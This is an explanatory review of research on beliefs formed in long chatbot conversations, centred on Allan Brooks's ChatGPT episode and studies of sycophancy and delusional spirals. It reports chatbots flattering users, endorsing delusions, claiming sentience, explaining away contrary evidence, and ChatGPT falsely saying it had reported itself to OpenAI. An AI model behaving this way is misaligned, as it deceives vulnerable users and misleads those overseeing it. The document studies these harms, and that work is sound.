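# Whether outside intervention can undo beliefs built in long relationships with AI

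## What it means to undo a belief formed with an AI

Some people who talk with a chatbot for weeks or months form beliefs that nobody around them can change. The belief may concern a scientific discovery, an illness, a spouse or the chatbot itself. The chatbot may be a companion AI, used for friendship, romance or emotional support, or an advisory AI, relied on for judgements about health, money, work or facts. One product often serves as both. An outside intervention is a deliberate attempt to change such a belief by anyone or anything other than the person and the AI that formed it, such as a relative, a clinician, a peer group, a company or a second AI. How much these attempts achieve is an open question.

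### The Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, had used ChatGPT for about two years before May 2025. He asked it for recipes, help with emails and, after his marriage ended, advice. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation drifted to whether mathematics describes nature at all. Brooks said that current methods looked to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after his first question about pi.

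Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence and developed a theory with it, "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory had broken standard encryption in tests, which he had no training to check, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He also came to believe that the mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient, as he recalled in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). The New York Times obtained his full chat history and analysed a subset of the conversations from 6 May onwards. Its investigation, which appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, puts the total at 300 hours over 21 days. Other accounts range from 19 days to a month, and the dated messages run from 6 to 24 May.

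Brooks himself was the most persistent doubter. He had not finished high school, and he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. Each time it said yes. Four old friends saw screenshots and were thrilled. His sons noticed that he had withdrawn from them, and his older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks mentioned this to ChatGPT on 19 May. In a reply that his lawyers reproduce in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT acknowledged that it all looked wild from the outside, said his brother had missed most of the process, and offered to draft a simpler version for him. By then Brooks was playing the matter down around his brother.

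Press accounts, including Fortune (2025), credit Google's chatbot Gemini with helping Brooks break free. Milton's chronology confirms this, but it also shows that Gemini had earlier encouraged him. Brooks had asked it a leading question, and Gemini answered that if the theory held up he would be a modern-day Einstein, which kept him going. He had also written to dozens of researchers about a message from aliens, and it unsettled him that none of them replied. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and described the discovery as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini answered that the odds of such a discovery were "extremely low (approaching 0%)". ChatGPT went on defending the theory, so Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, until he could no longer deny the answer and ChatGPT conceded that the discoveries were fake.

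The New York Times reporters thought Gemini reached its verdict because it received the whole story in a single message. When they gave Gemini and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, short excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Brooks's failed first attempt suggests that the wording of the question also mattered.

Afterwards Brooks told ChatGPT that he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone". He told NPR about his shame and suicidal thoughts, and called the episode the most traumatic thing in his life. He started seeing a therapist in July and sued OpenAI in November. At the end of the year he left recruiting to work for the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his suit among several that the court is coordinating.

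### Conviction, correction and entrenchment

Conviction is how sure a person is that a belief is true, and researchers usually ask people to rate it from 0 to 100. Nobody asked Brooks to rate his, but his 50-odd requests for reassurance suggest that it went up and down. Correction means telling a person that a claim is false and why. Brooks's brother hardly attempted this. He said that Brooks seemed ill, not that the mathematics failed. Gemini's second answer was a full correction.

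A belief is entrenched when good contrary evidence barely changes it or does not change it at all. For most of May, Brooks's belief looked entrenched to his family, but on 24 May he gave it up in one sitting because of evidence he had gone looking for. The researchers who ignored him were not intervening, since none of them was trying to change his mind, but they may have done as much to change it as Gemini did. The case therefore shows that a correction can end a belief its holder already doubts, but it offers little evidence about people who never seek one.

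### Four kinds of belief

At the height of the episode, Brooks believed that his theory broke encryption, that ChatGPT was sentient, and that agents in a black van might be coming for him. These are different kinds of belief, and help that changes one may have no effect on another.

The mildest kind of belief formed with an AI is a shifted opinion. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. The chatbot helps with the wording but also validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument based on that view and interprets the partner's later conduct the same way. A fact-check can't settle whether the partner is inconsiderate, but the partner or a mutual friend can supply the side of the story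 the user is missing. Researchers have measured how far corrections move opinions and factual beliefs after short conversations, but mostly in people who had no relationship with the AI.

An outsider can challenge a false factual belief by testing it. Milton describes Joe Alary, a man from Etobicoke who thought he was building a caring operating system and, along the way, a unified theory of physics. He still believed this after a stay in a psychiatric ward, but stopped after programmers he hired opened his files and found meaningless fragments of code, with each day's work saved over the last. Brooks, who now meets many such people, says in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* that spiritual delusions are harder to disprove than mathematical ones. One would expect this, since a programmer can't check a claim about spirits by inspecting files.

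Beliefs about the AI itself, such as that it is conscious or that it loves the user, are harder to identify because the same sentence can express very different states of mind. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten such states. A user who says "my chatbot is conscious" may be playing along for enjoyment, showing loyalty to an online community, or treating the chatbot as conscious out of caution, in case it is. None of these users quite believes it, so there is no belief to correct. A newcomer may believe it sincerely, because people ordinarily infer consciousness from behaviour, and may give it up once somebody explains how the system works. Another user wants it to be true and explains away every objection, for example by saying that the experts do not know the chatbot as he does. The most extreme cases are delusions,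 for which Peters recommends referral to mental-health professionals.

Peters also argues that irrationality alone is not a reason to correct a belief. He cites research in which users who saw their companion AI as more conscious also reported better mood, self-esteem and family relationships, but also findings that some users lost interest in human company. An outsider therefore has to consider how the belief affects the person. A belief may also persist as a feeling after the person accepts that it is false. The uncle of the Human Line Project's founder now accepts that his chatbot was not sentient but, his nephew says, still half wishes it had been.

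The fourth kind is a delusion within a mental illness. Psychiatry defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence, so correction is almost useless by definition, and treatment has to address the illness. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, find this definition rough because it does not cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiratial thinking. They also warn against grouping cases by what the belief is about. People with schizophrenia and people with Alzheimer's disease can both be convinced that their neighbours are spying on them, but they need different interventions. The same may be true of people convinced that a chatbot is a god. A person can also fall in love with a chatbot or pick up false ideas from one and still live in the same reality as everyone else, and may stop talking to relatives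 who treat him or her as psychotic. *An Echo Chamber of One*, a 2026 article on diagnosis, reserves the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use, leaving open whether the chatbot caused them.

Clinicians can disagree about which kind they are looking at. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

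### Beliefs without affection

People can form beliefs with an AI without having a bond with it. Guingrich and her co-authors describe a simpler process, belief offloading, in which a person uses an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief, so that part of the process happens outside their own mind. It is related to cognitive offloading, such as storing phone numbers in a device and no longer remembering them, but a belief, unlike a phone number, guides what a person does next.

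One definition of a belief formed with an AI has three conditions. Under uptake, the AI's answer is a real cause of the person's adopting the belief. Under formation, the person reasons or acts on it. Under integration, the belief persists and continues to influence decisions in other settings. For example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, is told "Waitrose", an upmarket chain, and shops there for months. Other people start to see the newcomer as rather posh, and eventually the newcomer does too, even though the newcomer's own values would have favored the cheaper ALDI. If the newcomer had asked for prices and distances and then chosen a shop, that would have been delegation, in which the AI does the research and the person makes the decision.

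The paper is conceptual and reports no data, but if Guingrich and colleagues are right, advisory AI creates a distinct problem for anyone trying to correct a belief. A person who believes something chiefly because the system endorsed it may have no reasons of their own to argue over. Beliefs based on the offloaded one can also persist after that one is corrected. Someone who lets a chatbot decide which news sources are reliable will then form many beliefs from those sources, and correcting one of them leaves the rest in place. Brooks began in this way. Before Lawrence emerged, he used the chatbot for everyday questions and always felt that it was right.

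### Four results that pass for undoing

The simplest result is lower conviction. Experimenters can express it as a retained effect, the share of a persuasion effect that is left after correction:

retained effect = (belief after correction − starting belief) ÷ (belief after persuasion − starting belief)

In a hypothetical case, a woman rates her belief in a claim at 40 before discussing it with a chatbot, 80 afterwards, and 50 after someone corrects the claim. The chatbot raised her rating by 40 points and 10 of them remain, so the retained effect is 10 ÷ 40, or one quarter. A retained effect of 0 would mean that her rating had returned to 40, and 1 would mean that the correction had done nothing. A figure above 1 would mean that the correction had strengthened her belief.

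The measure needs a rating from before the persuasion began, which is almost never available in real cases. An average can also hide entrenched believers, the people who matter most here. Suppose a hundred people go from 40 to 80, and their average after correction is 50. Everyone may have fallen to 50, or 75 people may have returned to 40 while 25 stayed at 80. The retained effect is one quarter in both cases, but only the second includes entrenched believers.

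People can change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. Brooks talked less about his discoveries in front of his brother but believed in them as firmly as ever, so a relative who judged by behaviour would have thought the challenge had worked. Conversely, some people want to stop using a chatbot but cannot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on users' own reports, found that deleting the app or the account worked for some, while others described it as difficult and unsuccessful.

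A person who gives up a belief formed with an AI may relapse within days, particularly if the chatbot is still on their phone. Members of the Human Line Project staff an online chat around the clock so that anyone tempted to return to the AI can talk to a person instead. Nobody has measured whether this prevents relapse.

The most demanding result is a restored ability to judge evidence, and the Brooks case is less reassuring on this point than its ending suggests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the transcripts through to the aftermath, describes what happened in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Brooks, who by then knew that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, told it to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it had done so, although it has no such function. Brooks was sceptical and pressed it, but a few hours later he asked it for the status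 of the report. He also wrote to OpenAI directly, so he still had some judgement. But he kept asking ChatGPT what was true after he had given up the belief, and he had given it up by trusting a different chatbot.

That chatbot happened to be right. A belief is not false or harmful just because someone formed or changed it with an AI, and this applies to all four results. When Brooks's small dog ate a large helping of shepherd's pie, ChatGPT told him that it would probably not be fatal, and no one needed to undo that belief. If a chatbot moves a person from 40 to 80 on a true claim, the best retained effect is 1. An outsider has to establish that a belief is false or harmful before trying to undo it.

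### What kind of evidence exists

Nielsen and Osler wrote in May 2026 that the field had no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection since then, with 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and the most common theme among those was belief in AI consciousness (46.1%). Only 8 of the 185 reports mentioned recovery, but this is not a recovery rate, because the survey form for relatives had no question about recovery and the raters agreed poorly on when to code it. Respondents had chosen to report harm and nobody verified their accounts, so Morrin and colleagues draw no conclusions about prevalence or cause.

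Chat logs are a better record than memory of how a person formed a false belief with an AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs of delusional spirals, long runs of conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up an increasingly false belief together. In one message, a participant tells the chatbot that it is "just an AI" and may have lied, then adds that a true friend would not walk away after one fight. Logs like this can show that a user stayed attached to the chatbot after realizing this, but not what an outsider could have done about it.

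*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to simulate a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees and flatters at the expense of accuracy. Forcing the chatbot to stick to facts makes delusional spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The model shows that these spirals can happen in principle, but not how often they do.

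These sources are also less independent than they look, because the Human Line Project collected the 185 reports, helped with the chat-log study, puts journalists in touch with its members and employs Brooks. Agreement among the sources may partly reflect who joins this one support group. Other evidence for or against outside intervention has to come from short experiments with AI persuasion and from older research into delusions, high-control groups and romance fraud.

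Nobody has yet run a decisive trial, which would recruit people who hold a false belief after months of emotionally invested conversation with an AI, randomly assign them to different kinds of help, and measure their conviction, behaviour and judgement before the help, just after it and many months later. Random assignment matters because people recover for reasons unrelated to the help they receive. Some, like Brooks, look for a correction when they already partly doubt the belief. Others may have an acute and transient psychotic disorder, which Nielsen and Osler suspect in many of the published cases and which can clear within weeks or even days. Without random assignment, the last person to intervene would get the credit in either case.

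## How long AI conversations build conviction

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discoveries were real. Each repeated yes added little evidence, since it came from the same chatbot in the same conversation, but a person who hears yes 20 times will usually feel surer than one who hears it once. Most explanations of delusional spirals start from the mistake of treating repeated answers as new evidence. This explains well how a user can become convinced during one conversation. It is less clear whether months of conversation strengthen a belief further, and the few experiments that have followed people for weeks mostly found small effects.

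### The loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between a biased person and a biased chatbot. The title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. A user voices an idea, perhaps only a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees and adds to it, such as by offering a reason or a next step. Chatbots lean towards agreement because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The user takes the reply as the view of a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a firmer version of the idea. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes this firmer version, so the next round starts from there.

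The details a chatbot adds to a belief can matter as much as its agreement. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) recount press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised him for being observant, then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. His suspicion now had specific details that fitted his own life. The researchers call this hyperpersonalized generation, and suggest that it works together with sycophancy and chatbots' tendency to copy a user's writing style. They add that a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated and ends the conversation, whereas a chatbot can continue indefinitely.

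There is little direct evidence for the whole loop. Dohnány and colleagues tested it by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played an employee with a set degree of paranoia about an incident at work, and the other a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. The result shows how this model responds to paranoid text, but no human took part, so it doesn't show how people respond to the model. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and Augustin and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis.

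The role of affection is also uncertain. Dohnány and colleagues expect people who trust a chatbot as a companion to question it less, but they cite only one direct test, which used general-knowledge questions. In that test, people who thought the chatbot was intelligent shifted their beliefs towards its answers, and seeing it as conscious predicted the shifts less well. An AI used only for advice may therefore be able to drive the loop even if the user feels no bond with it.

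### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore, Anthis and colleagues, provides the fullest record of real delusional spirals. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The 11 logs with dated messages each span between 346 and 1,006 days. The team wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a declaration of love or a claim to be conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message.

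Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages in the paper's chart, but the paper's introduction gives a figure above 80%. The most common form was praise or encouragement, which appeared in 65% of chatbot messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in 29.4% of theirs. This difference is consistent with chatbots adding to users' beliefs as well as repeating them, but chatbot messages also tend to be longer, so coders have more text in which to find delusional ideas.

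Some of these rates are more reliable than others. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand, 20 for each code. Most of the human raters agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged for claims of sentience, and on 8 of the 12 it had flagged for delusional thinking by users. Gemini also flagged 37.5% of messages for chatbots ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation, but the raters agreed on only 4 of the 13 flagged messages in the sample, so the true rate is probably much lower.

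In one log, a user who had come to believe that a chatbot was sentient gave it articles and accounts from personal contacts that suggested it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that the discovery had put the user in danger because unnamed others had worked hard to suppress it. Gemini flagged chatbots explaining away contrary evidence in only 2.7% of messages, but the hand-checked sample contains no confirmed instance, so nobody knows how common this is.

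All 19 users expressed friendship or a similar bond with the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest in at least five messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages.

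That last result comes from comparing messages at the same relative position in their conversations. At the halfway point, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 100-message conversation has 50. The result therefore shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, but not whether affection prolongs a conversation or people who talk for hours become affectionate. Moore and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation. Of the 14 users with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, so conversations did not generally grow longer over the months.

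The way the logs were selected also limits what they can show. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project or news coverage, and all had come forward because something had gone wrong. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so a 65% rate of praise might be typical of spirals or of chatbots in general. The study can describe delusional conversations, but it can't show how often long conversations become delusional.

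### Why agreement feels like evidence

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who is free of wishful thinking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, trace the error to how the chatbot chooses its examples. Suppose a user has a guess, h\*, about how something works and asks for more evidence, d. An honest informant draws d from the true process, p(d | true process), while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), the cases that the guess already predicts. A user who mistakes the second kind of evidence for the first becomes surer of h\*, even though the evidence hasn't tested it.

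Users can each grow more confident in their own guesses without changing the average belief, so an experiment that reported only the average would miss this growth in confidence. The guesses differ, and the changes cancel out. If d₀ is what users knew at the start and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then the average belief in a hypothesis h over many users stays the same, E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

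Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed, but that sequence fits both rules. A sequence such as 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule, would expose the mistake.

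When the chatbot showed even numbers from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which sequences to show, 5.9% found it, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did when the chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. When the chatbot was instructed to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1, so compliments were not the main problem. The confidence result is less secure than the discovery result, because 16.1% of the random-list group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Participants also had no stake in the answer, and the median participant finished in under six minutes.

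### A perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, follow the same error through a long conversation. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She begins at 50% on some question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

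1. She states an opinion, picked in proportion to her current belief. At 70%, she voices that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
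4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial, and the next round begins.

Each reply in favour of one side multiplies that side's odds by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). If she starts at 50%, twelve more replies for one side than for the other are enough to take her past 99%. Her odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is a probability of a little over 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

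Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals, in which the simulated user became sure of something false, almost never happened. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, they happened in half of the conversations, and in the other half the user became equally sure of the truth. The chatbot amplified whichever answer she leaned towards early on, with no aim of persuading her of either. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

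The simulations also test two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to facts does not end the spirals, because it can still select which facts to report. A user who doubts vaccines can hear about a real allergic reaction and never about the study that found no link to autism. The other remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so she estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She then spirals much less often. But when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, she notices the pattern and stops trusting the replies.

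Combining the remedies helps less than one might hope. The truthful sycophant does more damage to a forewarned user than the one that invents things, probably because selected true facts are harder to recognize as flattery. This is consistent with what happened to Brooks and to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Both men suspected at some point that their chatbots were flattering them but kept talking to them.

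Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans can resist a chatbot's influence. But a real person has one advantage over this reasoner, whose only source of evidence is the chatbot. A real person can also ask a relative or a second chatbot, or notice that experts aren't answering their emails. The model fits a user who has stopped listening to anyone else better than it fits an ordinary user.

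### The same error in odds

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. He describes it to a chatbot four times, and it agrees each time. Its agreement isn't evidence, because it would have agreed with anything, but he treats each yes as strong independent evidence that triples the odds. Four triplings multiply the odds by 81, so 1 to 9 becomes 81 to 9, or 9 to 1. Someone who tries to correct the belief now faces a user who is 90% sure of it.

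His sister then tells him that the discovery is wrong. He respects her judgement as much as the chatbot's, so he gives her objection the same weight as one of its replies and divides the odds by three. That leaves 3 to 1, or 75%, so he is still far surer than when he began.

Suppose instead that she says nothing about the discovery and persuades him that the chatbot's agreement carried no information. All four triplings disappear, and his odds return to 1 to 9.

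| Stage | Odds | Conviction | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 1 to 9 | 10% | – |
| After four empty confirmations | 9 to 1 | 90% | – |
| After one contrary voice of equal strength | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.81 |
| After he accepts that the confirmations were empty | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0 |

The gap between the two approaches widens with each confirmation. After 40 confirmations, the sister would need 40 equally strong objections to bring him back to 10%, whereas discrediting the source would still take one step. He may also repeat her objection to the chatbot that same evening, and if he counts its rebuttal as tripling the odds again, he is back at 90%.

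People don't actually multiply odds, and someone fond of a chatbot may find it harder to accept that its agreement was worthless than that one claim was wrong. The arithmetic shows only which admission would undo more of his belief if he made it.

### Flattery in ordinary decisions

In practice, people seem to discount flattery quite well. The strongest evidence is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30 that included forecasting the stock market, investing money and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

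The ordinary chatbot favored participants' existing leanings, offering 63% more arguments for them than against them. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the two sides to move apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but even then the two sides were no further apart than when people decided alone.

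Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information. The forewarned user in the simulations does the same. Two findings support this view. The chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, on matters of both taste and fact. A chatbot can therefore make a person's choice more moderate while also making the person more confident in it.

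*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than their own thoughts would. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the difference between the two versions remains. A user in a quarrel also has less basis for discounting the chatbot's agreement, since the chatbot has only the user's side of the story and no independent facts to offer.

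The evidence on political attitudes is disputed. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann stress that, in the same experiments, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes and chatbots given explicit instructions had an effect only sometimes.

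### Whether length itself entrenches

Those experiments lasted minutes, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran one of the few that lasted months (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, long enough for trust in it to rise. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

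Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

However, the covert arguments were rare. Only a third of the people in that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income after five weeks, and it took changes to the platform to raise the figure to 60%. Those whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The passages naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The experiment therefore tested the effects of long acquaintance with a chatbot much more than those of long exposure to an argument.

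Twelve weeks of familiarity did not make a chatbot's passing remarks persuasive. People who trusted the chatbot more before the covert phase changed their opinions slightly more than others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rarity of these remarks does not fully explain the result either. Compared with the bottom third, the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, yet their opinions moved no further.

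A month of daily conversation appeared to affect how people thought and felt about the AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

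At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. People can thus find a chatbot harder to give up even as they enjoy it less, so a relative who waits for the novelty to wear off may find that the attachment remains.

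After a month, people who had talked to warm versions also scored 4.93 points higher on a scale of belief that AI really is conscious than people who had talked to cool ones. After a single conversation, the gap was 0.88 points, which was not statistically significant. This is the best experimental sign, though a modest one, that repetition matters for the kind of belief found in spirals. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and nobody had randomly assigned people to one conversation or to a month of them. The 20 sessions also add up to less than three and a half hours, compared with the about 300 hours Brooks spent in three weeks.

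Without repetition, the effects of AI persuasion mostly fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for positions on British policy in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later (median ten), 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about one seventh of its original size, without any of the corrections that other researchers have tested after AI persuasion. The effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

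### Why spirals can still be real

None of this refutes the chat logs, because the experiments and the spirals differ in who brings up the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and their chatbot argued against whatever view a user held. It had to wait for openings to do so, which the researchers struggled to create. In a spiral, the user raises the subject, wants the idea to be true, often because it makes them special, and asks for more, so nearly every message gives the chatbot an opening.

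An AI's agreement with people's views can't fully explain why long conversations build conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 was instructed to strengthen some participants' existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they raised it, even when GPT-4 had those instructions.

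The most likely reason is that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side on immigration, so a chatbot that repeats them adds little. Confidence did rise in the number puzzle, where the guess was only minutes old and all further evidence came from the chatbot. Brooks's theory resembled the puzzle more than it resembled a political opinion, because nobody else had a view of "chronoarithmics" for him to compare with ChatGPT's. This explanation relies on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, but researchers could test whether conviction grows fastest when a belief is new and the chatbot is the only source of evidence about it.

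Averages can also fail to reflect rare cases of serious harm. Augustin and colleagues quote OpenAI figures that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases. But even if it had caused them all, an experiment with 3,160 people would include about two such users, too few for their beliefs to visibly affect the average.

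The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also depended on the conversation ending. Their participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, and nobody renewed the argument afterward. A person in a spiral hears the argument again the next day, in a new and more personal form, so the belief has no comparable period in which to fade.

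## What correction achieves when there is no relationship

Correction can reverse AI persuasion within minutes, much faster than the effect fades by itself, at least in people who have little to lose by changing their minds. Researchers have tested this on volunteers who talked to an AI once, usually about a subject on which they had no settled view, and learned the truth straight afterwards. An outside intervention will rarely face easier conditions. In some of these experiments, the correction more than cancelled the AI's effect. In others, people kept the opinion even after learning that an AI had steered them, probably because they were told only about the source, whereas the more successful corrections rebutted particular claims.

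### A correction that went past the starting point

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A chatbot then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The median conversation lasted about five minutes.

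Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. As a correction, the people it had misled first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

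The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as willingly. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the correction and ended 3.2 below the start. (The figures do not add up exactly because they come from slightly different statistical estimates.) The retained effects are:

- first experiment: −5.8 ÷ 13.6 = −0.43
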